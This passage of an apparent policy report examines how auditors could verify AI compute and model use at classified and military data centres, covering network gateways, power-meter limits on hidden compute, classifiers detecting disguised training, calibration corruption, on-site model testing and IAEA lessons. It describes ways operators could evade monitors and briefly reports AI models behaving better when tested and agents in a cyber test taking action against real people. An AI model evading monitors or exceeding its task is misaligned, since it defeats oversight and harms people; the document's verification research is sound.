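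The remedy is to make models give exactly the same output every time they receive the same input. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that does this in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed. An agreement could require operators to use such software and to record the settings for every job. Without that requirement, the gateway would give weak protection against the theft of a model from a large commercial site.

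### Where to re-execute secret work

The auditor needs somewhere to rerun the work without seeing the operator's code, weights or customer data. Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. The operator would bring in the stored data, and the auditor would bring secret tests. The centre would check the data against the earlier hashes, so the operator could not substitute a cleaned-up version, then run the tests and release only the agreed results.

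Nobody has built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues include a realistic plan for one in their list of remaining research. Its location is also a political problem, because the host country could seize the contents if the agreement collapsed. A military would have to send records of secret work to a building that a rival had helped build.

Cankaya would instead keep the re-execution inside the inspected facility, in an air-gapped room. No confidential data would leave, even encrypted. Powerful computers would repeat the work, while a few very simple devices compared hashes and controlled what came out. Each side would supply its own devices, and the results would have to agree.

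A military host would probably find the air-gapped room easier to accept. But the auditor's secret tests would then be on the host's land, where the host might learn them and prepare for the next round. A commercial developer with several sites might prefer the neutral centre, since one building could serve all of its sites.

### Work whose results never leave

The gateway checks information leaving the hall but doesn't stop hidden work inside it. A company that secretly trains a model must eventually move it out or sell access to it, and either would send traffic through the gateway.

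An air-gapped military site that uses its own results can avoid much of this check. It could train a model and run it on the same closed network, and an officer could read the model's answer on a screen and leave the site with that information. The gateway's records would correctly show that no data had left through a monitored cable.

The gateway is therefore most useful at a commercial site on base land, or around the commercial hall of a shared site. At a shared site, a cable from the commercial hall into the Army's hall would count as a way out. To examine work inside a military hall, auditors would need taps on the internal network between the accelerators. These taps could capture the numbers that chips exchange as they compute, but they would be much more intrusive than the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues are preparing a separate paper on such taps.

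Incoming information is also hard to control, because customers' requests can contain almost anything. An operator could hide instructions or training data among them, and the present design does not prevent this.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, so an auditor with a power meter could try to estimate how much computing took place, but some calculations use much more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how precisely the chip stores each number. The same meter reading could therefore represent a small number of high-energy operations or a much larger number of low-energy ones.

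They calculated β, the most hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period. β is the smaller of two limits:

- **Energy limit:** *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *c* + *E* / (*c* × *M*)
- **Time limit:** (1 − *h*) × *g*

The terms have these meanings:

- *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and the least energy that one declared operation might have used. If the declared work was cheap but could have been expensive, the difference was available for hidden work.
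- *c* is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The lower it is, the more hidden operations the spare energy would pay for.
- *E* is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, such as keeping an idle chip switched on.
- *M* is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period, using the declared number format.
- *g* is how many times faster the hidden work could run than the declared work, if it used a simpler number format.

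For the A100, with the declared number format already confirmed, *r*ₘₐₓ is 2.19 picojoules, *r*ₘᵢₙ is 1.10 and *c* is 0.51. Over one second, *E* is 41.2 joules and *M* is 312 trillion operations. The hidden work could run twice as fast, so *g* is 2. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of the machine. The energy limit is then 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

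The meter thus cannot rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the machine's ordinary capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations may use the faster format. It is a cautious upper limit because it sets every unknown to the value that most helps a cheat, and a real job might not be able to combine all those values. To find out how much a cheat could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. In one pair, the job with hidden work concealed the equivalent of 41% of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%.

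More information brings the upper limit down. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What the auditor also knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a tested piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power lies in a narrower range | 0.059 |

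The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which also affects its energy use. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of determining clock speed is ready for use at a site the auditor distrusts. An antenna beside the rack might eventually measure it. Until then, re-execution leaves β at about 1. The next condition restricts what the cheat is doing, which the auditor cannot observe. No auditor could therefore rely on the value 0.059 today, but it shows what a meter might contribute to a fuller inspection.

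In a hall of 10,000 accelerators, like the Army's in the earlier example, the operator could hide work equal to the full capacity of 4,100 accelerators at 0.41. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine months. At 0.059, the hidden capacity would equal 590 accelerators, which would need more than five years to do the same. These figures are only an illustration, because the measurements came from single A100s and nobody has worked out the bound for many chips sharing a power supply.

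The nine-month figure probably overstates the danger from training, because the hidden operations in the experiment used a number format that Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for training a frontier model. Even so, a power total would be poor evidence that a hall had kept to a training limit unless the auditor could also re-run the computations and get a trusted reading of the clock speed.

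### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

A chip's power use also rises and falls during a job. Training has a pattern that answering questions lacks, because the computer repeatedly processes a batch of data and then updates the model's weights. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data could not reliably identify what a data centre was running. Experiments in 2026 showed that this judgement was too pessimistic for single chips.

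In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking about ten million readings a second. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which is quieter than the rest of a training step.

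They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four forms of disguise. They tested a classifier on each form after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the forms at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest form 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

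*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings taken every second from the chips themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. On the hardest disguised work, made by people who could study the classifier, it was right 43–87% of the time. When training used several chips together, it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised work.

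An operator who controls the software could send the auditor false numbers in place of these readings, or replay old ones, and a better classifier would not help. Outside measurement avoids this weakness, and a probe could expose some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's chip with the reading from an ordinary smart plug at the wall for 49 kinds of work. An auditor could make the same comparison in a data hall, although it would check only the power reading.

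Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. The monitor raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

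A probe on every accelerator would be a large installation. The team that calculated the power bound has also tested a single meter for a whole site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. Because the rhythm speeds up and slows down, they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a drifting signal. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

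| Study | Where the readings come from | What they tested | Results on undisguised work | Results on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on one chip's power cables | one H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected for the hardest form; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chips' own sensors | nine GPU models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest work |
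| Kimpson | probe on one chip's power supply | one H200 | one false alarm in 8.8 hours | all 188 scored episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | one meter for the site | simulated data | at least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% of runs detected within a day |

The site-meter results come entirely from simulation, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring was enough to detect at least 87% of the runs, because evidence accumulated across periods. Longer monitoring would not have detected most of the rest. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the increase were the same at full scale, 10,000 accelerators that could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days would need about 223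 days.

A detected rhythm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Some scientific programs have a similar rhythm, and inference on large batches of documents can too. The test also gives little information about the size of a run. It would help at a hall whose operator had promised to do no training. At the shared site in the earlier example, though, the developer may train up to a limit, so the meter would also detect permitted training.

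### False alarms across 10,000 accelerators

Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours was for a single accelerator. If each of 10,000 accelerators had the same rate, inspectors would receive 10,000 ÷ 8.8, or about 1,100, false alarms an hour, too many to investigate one by one.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because the accelerator was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent only 0.475 hours on declared inference. The monitor raised no alarm in that time, but the test was too short to show that the alarm rate is low. Kimpson puts the upper limit at 6.3 alarms an hour, which would mean up to 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy accelerators.

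Inspectors could reduce the burden by investigating only when at least 100 alarms occur in the same minute. At 1,100 false alarms an hour, an average minute would have about 19. If false alarms were independent, 100 in one minute would almost never happen by chance, whereas a hidden run on 1,000 accelerators should set off far more than that. An operator who stayed below the threshold by using fewer than 100 accelerators would need over 30 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But false alarms may not be independent, since a software update that reached every machine at once could set off thousands. Kimpson tested only one accelerator.

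A single meter for the whole site avoids multiplying the error rate by the number of chips. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to give a false alarm 0.1% of the time. If auditors ran it daily at a site that behaved like the simulation, they could expect about one false alarm every 1,000 days.

Network records produce mismatches too. Cankaya notes that a hash may innocently fail to match because of a *bit flip*, in which cosmic radiation changes a stored 1 to a 0. A cheat can exploit such excuses if inspectors accept them all, but the agreement will soon break down if every error is treated as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors. They should also agree on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which starts an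 inquiry without implying guilt.

### Why inspectors must control the calibration recording

Kimpson's monitor needs a recording of normal work on the operator's own hardware. If the recording leaves out a declared activity, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. In one test, Kimpson left out idle time, and the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the machine was idle. Inspectors would notice and make a new recording.

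A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors think they are recording ordinary work, the monitor may learn to classify training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, including training in less than a tenth of the recording could be enough to hide some later training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working well.

Inspectors therefore have to choose when to record and be present during the recording. They also need evidence that no training is under way, which they could perhaps get by re-executing the work the operator says it is running. They should record on several days, because a reference made from about four minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

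Afterwards, inspectors can test the monitor by having the operator run a known training job and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. The job has to resemble what a cheating operator might do, because in one of Kimpson's tests a corrupted monitor still caught more than 99% of openly run training but missed a disguised run completely.

These conditions are reasonable in a commercial hall that serves a few models. They suit an Army hall poorly, because the recording has to include every kind of declared work. The host would have to let inspectors witness each military application, or at least know when it was running, and a new application would set off alarms until the inspectors returned.

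Using a classifier trained elsewhere would avoid the need to make a recording at the site, but the classifier may not work well there. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to the new recordings. One classified all the work of reading users' prompts as training, and the other failed to detect the best-disguised run. The whole-site meter also needs calibration, but a general recording that includes no large training runs might be enough.

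### What the sensors could reveal to the auditor

A host has good reason to worry about these instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover AI models' design and weights. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. An auditor's probe on a military accelerator might collect some of the same information.

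Even a crude power meter shows when a hall is busy. If the Army used its models to plan operations, a sudden rise in power use at night might warn another country that an operation was about to begin. Network hashes hide the contents of messages, but the number of hashes could show how much traffic there was, unless the gateway sent them at a constant rate.

The host should therefore ask for the least detailed measurement that can support the claim. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many readings. One meter for a whole hall should also reveal less about any single job than a probe on each chip. The raw readings could stay on site behind an information barrier that released only an alarm, but the auditor would then have to be sure the barrier worked. Delaying the results by some weeks would make them less useful for spying but still let an auditor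 detect a training run that lasted months.

Sensors can also pick up things that have nothing to do with AI. Cankaya's design includes radio and sound detectors to check that the servers have no secret way to send data past the gateway. On a military base, a radio detector might also record the base's own transmissions. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections raise fewer security concerns. At the data centres planned on American bases, the host may refuse an instrument because of what it could record from the rest of the base.

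## Testing the models inside and reporting the findings

Power meters and network taps can show that a model is running, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon or act against its users' instructions. An auditor has to test the model itself to find that out. The weights can stay on site, because the auditor can bring the tests in and take only agreed results out.

### Taking the tests to the model

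Inside an air-gapped hall, a test could run as follows:

1. The auditor and the host agree on the claim to check, the scoring rules and the results that may leave the building.
2. The auditor gives the host a hash of the test questions, but not the questions, as a guard against later changes.
3. The auditor brings in the questions on a disc, which the host scans for malicious software and keeps.
4. Cleared testers put the questions to an isolated copy of the model. An uncleared auditor could watch under escort while the host's staff ran the test, but only if nobody had trained the model on secrets that it might repeat.
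5. A security officer checks the results and releases the agreed summary.

A score out of 1,000 carries only about ten bits of information, so nobody could hide much in it. The host has more reason to worry about the score itself, because other countries could use a high mark for finding software flaws to judge how good the military's model is. The host may therefore release only a pass or a fail, so readers won't know whether the model passed easily or barely.

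If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The Pentagon system that runs Grok processes nearly two billion tokens a day, or about a million requests if each takes 2,000 tokens. If 1% of those requests resembled the test questions, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 30 dangerous answers a day.

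### Which copy to test and who keeps the logs

The auditor should first check that the classified copy is the model that outsiders have already tested. The developer and the host could each hash their weights. The auditor should supply a new random number for both to put at the front of the file before hashing, so that a dishonest host can't repeat the expected hash and needs the complete weights to get the right answer. A match shows that the host has the original model, but not that its users' answers come from that model. To check this, the auditor could send requests through the live service and see whether the original gives the same replies.

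Even identical weights can behave differently with other filters, standing instructions or connected tools, so the auditor may need to test several versions.

| Version tested | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | the most dangerous help the model can give | whether the filters work |
| Public version | how the model treats ordinary customers | how a government copy behaves |
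| Classified copy with its actual settings | how it treats military users | what happens after the settings change |
| Copy with further military training | whether that training weakened the safeguards | how staff use it |

The difference between the public and military versions is already disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

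An auditor with access to both models would need little testing to find out how they differ. Suppose the public version refused 30% of a set of borderline requests and the military version refused 10%. Sending about 60 requests to each would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The developer knows the model best but has a product to sell, while outside testers may lack either clearances or independence from the host. Only a government can write the tests on some subjects, because the right answers are secret.

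The full questions and answers should stay on site in a container that both sides have sealed, and the auditor should take away a hash of them. If someone disputed the findings a year later, a second cleared team could open the container and confirm that nobody had altered the questions and answers. The host could still destroy them, but the auditor would find out.

### What government testers do now

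The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret environment in 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency and Anthropic later built a filter for harmful nuclear conversations. NNSA supplied warning signs it could safely share, and Anthropic used them to write artificial conversations for training and testing the filter. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the filter caught about 95% of the harmful test questions without a false alarm. The agency's secret knowledge improved a public product, but outsiders still cannot read the classified findings.

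The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests a wider range of dangers. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes 2024 agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

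In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies may take part in the testing.

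A month later, in June, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, in charge of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

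The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It covers new models before release, so it doesn't provide for checks on copies already running on a classified network. In August the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's own access to models is not guaranteed either, since parts of it lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

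CAISI also began to publish less. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The pause seems to have been partial, since NIST's publication list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But all the models named in the list's 2026 assessments are Chinese, so the public can learn little from it about the American models the Pentagon uses.

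The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

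That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has had to restrict its own tests. In August it reported that AI agents in a cyber test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most testing by 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. An air gap would keep such an agent off the internet, but the agent might still attack military machines on the same network, which is a strong reason to test an isolated copy.

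### Commercial models already on classified networks

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it, and the laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI said that work on nuclear security would involve a selective review of uses and safety advice from its cleared researchers. The arrangement gave OpenAI some view of classified work, but no role for an outside auditor was announced.

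The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A lawsuit described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers a deployment on classified networks. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the department announced further deals for such networks in May 2026, with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX.

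*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name, describes OpenAI's terms in unusual detail. The military uses the models through a cloud service, and OpenAI runs and can update the filters. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the military does not use its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

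This is more than a promise in a usage policy, because the company controls part of the system. But "in the loop" could mean reading suspicious conversations or attending a monthly meeting. OpenAI is also checking a paying customer, and its published terms give outsiders no right to check either of them. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe OpenAI's claim that the contract excludes Pentagon spy agencies. Carson has an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic partly funds a political group he co-founded. An outside auditor with access to the signed contract could settle the question.

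The Pentagon also relies on its suppliers to warn it about dangers. Its contracts have them forecast the risks of upcoming models, including their own, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. A supplier may know about a danger before anyone else, but it has a reason to play it down. Suppliers also can't count on keeping their access. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over whether the company could restrict military uses of its models.

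### After the model enters the network

A test done before a model enters a classified network covers only the copy and settings that the auditor examined. Military staff may later train the model on their own data, connect it to new tools or use it for something that nobody tested. Recent models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so good results are weaker evidence of how they behave in everyday use.

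*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to govern models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove safeguards built into the model, but filters outside it may survive, so an auditor should find out who controls them. OpenAI controls the filters in its cloud arrangement, but a laboratory that holds the weights on its own machine may be able to bypass them.

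The host could record a hash of the model's weights and settings every day and report any change, which would trigger a new test. This would reveal nothing about military operations, but the auditor would need sealed equipment to be sure that the hash came from the live system.

To check how staff use the model, someone has to read what they ask it. If 0.1% of conversations broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample at two minutes per conversation would take a cleared inspector 100 hours. Records of AI agents, which can work on one task for hours, would take much longer. The host will object that the conversations contain military plans. It could delay the inspection until the planned operations were over, or have its own inspector general read the conversations, which would make the inspection somewhat less independent.

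### From the classified report to the public statement

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give their full report to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a redacted or summarised version. Every report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. At a classified site, the host would also have to approve any information before it leaves.

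| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full classified report | cleared officials, legislators and company staff | test questions, answers, logs, weaknesses and the reasons for refusals |
| Redacted report | regulators, and the public where possible | methods, general results, number of refusals and recommendations |
| Bare public statement | everyone | scope, conclusion, refusals, remaining doubt and expiry date |

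A host could remove embarrassing findings by calling them secret. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and lets people with authorised access challenge a classification. The auditor's contract should preserve that right. The two sides should also agree before the visit which sentences the public statement may contain, including unfavourable ones. Otherwise, the findings could stay secret altogether, as they did at Groom Lake.

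Nuclear inspectors differ greatly in how much they publish. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes findings about individual buildings but leaves out the classified parts. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also regularly publishes reports on the two AWE warhead sites. Readers can therefore learn about a particular fault and later see whether the operator fixed it.

The IAEA publishes much less about individual plants. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it needs its board's approval and the consent of the states directly concerned to publish even summary information about a state's nuclear material. Detailed reports on countries such as Iran go to the board as restricted documents, although journalists often obtain them within hours.

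Every year the IAEA publishes a statement whose wording depends on the strength of the evidence. For some states with an Additional Protocol, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state without one, such as Brazil, it can say only that *declared* nuclear material did. Specialists understand that the second wording does not rule out a hidden plant, but most other readers would miss the difference. An AI auditor should use equally consistent wording and state what that wording does not rule out.

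Here is a sample statement for the shared site in the earlier example, where the developer has 40,000 accelerators and the Army has 10,000. The findings are invented.

> From 3 to 14 May, inspectors examined the developer's hall and one AI model that both the developer and the Army use. They did not enter the Army's hall. They checked 300 of the developer's 40,000 accelerators, chosen at random, and all matched the inventory. If 1% had been missing or fake, this check would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The model on the Army's network matched the developer's original and, with the Army's settings, passed the agreed tests for help with biological and cyber attacks. The Army refused to let inspectors test a version that it had trained further or read records of how its staff use the model, so inspectors draw no conclusion about that version or about military use. Inspectors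 relied on the developer's records for what its chips computed, and they cannot rule out a hidden training run at this site or elsewhere. The audit reached AAL-2, with an added hardware check. This conclusion expires on 14 November, or earlier if anyone changes the tested model or its safeguards.

The expiry date follows Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The Army might object that the fourth paragraph reveals the existence of a specially trained model. The inspectors could then say only that the Army had refused two requests and that they could draw no conclusion about its use of AI. If they left out the refusals, readers might think the Army's models had passed too.

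### Trusting an auditor whose evidence is secret

Even if the auditors' public statement is careful, the public has to trust them without seeing their evidence. The auditors may be mistaken, or reluctant to offend the government that granted their clearances. This objection is serious because critics cannot examine the evidence, which is the usual remedy.

Using several audit teams could reduce the chance of missing a problem. If each of three teams had a 20% chance of missing it, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But their errors would not be independent if all three relied on the same falsified log. Each team should therefore collect its own evidence and, where possible, answer to a different body. An allied government's institute could supply one team, though the host might not share its most sensitive work with that team.

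The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for frontier models and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These centres rely on defence funding but not on AI developers' money, so their assessment of a commercial model would be more convincing than their assessment of an Army data hall.

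Legislators offer a different check. Members of Congress can receive classified information without a background investigation, so they can compare the full report with the public statement and object if the statement is misleading. Their letters have been less effective at getting findings published. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded an explanation by 1 September for the blocked reports. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and its assessments of American models had not returned to its publication list. Legislative review would work better if the law required a full report by a fixed date.

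Auditors can also publish their methods without their results. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. CAISSI moved toward this in November with a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

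The government has been much more secretive about its testing framework for frontier models. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). After a lawsuit, the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little of the framework (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group that had sued (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some test questions must stay secret, or developers could train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding the scoring rules or the names of the bodies that run the tests.

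For a commercial model, published methods are the best of these replies, because outsiders can repeat the tests on the public version and a hash can connect that version to the classified copy. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model that exists only inside a military site, so the auditors' track record matters more. A cleared team independent of the audit could secretly give the auditors models with known faults, such as a disabled filter or a hidden instruction. The public could then learn, without seeing any of the military's own models, how many of those faults the auditors found.

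## Responding when entry is refused or a site is undeclared

When a host turns inspectors away, they still have to decide what they can conclude and whom to tell. The IAEA has faced this problem in Iran since June 2025. Its letters and reports suggest five steps that an auditor stopped at an Army gate could also follow:

1. Record the refusal in writing, including what the inspectors asked to see, who refused and why.
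2. Offer another way to check the same claim. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of one plant in Tehran if it could not do so at the plant. An AI auditor could ask for logs stored elsewhere or a live video tour.
3. Narrow the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports, and warn the host in advance.
4. Escalate to someone with power over the party that refused. For a developer's hall on a base, that might be a state regulator for the developer and Congress for the commander.
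5. Gather evidence from outside the fence, which can begin on the first day.

### Inspectors worked inside Fordow for 15 years

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is probably harder to break into than any data centre planned for an American base. Iran built it inside a mountain at a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom, and told the IAEA about it only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to expose it. Inspectors entered the following month and kept returning until June 2025.

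In January 2023, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors arrived unannounced at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples from the plant contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Although the plant was guarded and built inside a mountain, inspectors could catch the undeclared change because Iran was still letting them in.

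### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States bombed Fordow and two other sites on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

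Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. Iran then admitted inspectors, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. Iran did not open the bombed sites. When the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran on 20 November, Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

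American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. Since then its inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

As the IAEA lost access in Iran, it could conclude less. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms, and the rest is an estimate. A year later, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location, or tell whether Iran was still enriching uranium. In its yearly statement on Iran, it could no longer make even the weaker of its usual findings, that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It reported that it could draw no conclusion about the material it had been unable to verify.

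Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An AI agreement should therefore require coordinates and floor plans with every declaration.

### How a record decays

Continuity of knowledge depends on regular checks. IAEA guidelines call for a monthly check of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so inspectors had missed about 17 checks by mid-November 2026. The agency's reports still list Iran's stockpile as 440.9 kilograms, but that was the amount on a single day in 2025. Bombs may since have destroyed some of the material, and Iran may have moved some. The record of Iran's centrifuges is even older,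 because Iran stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that make them in February 2021.

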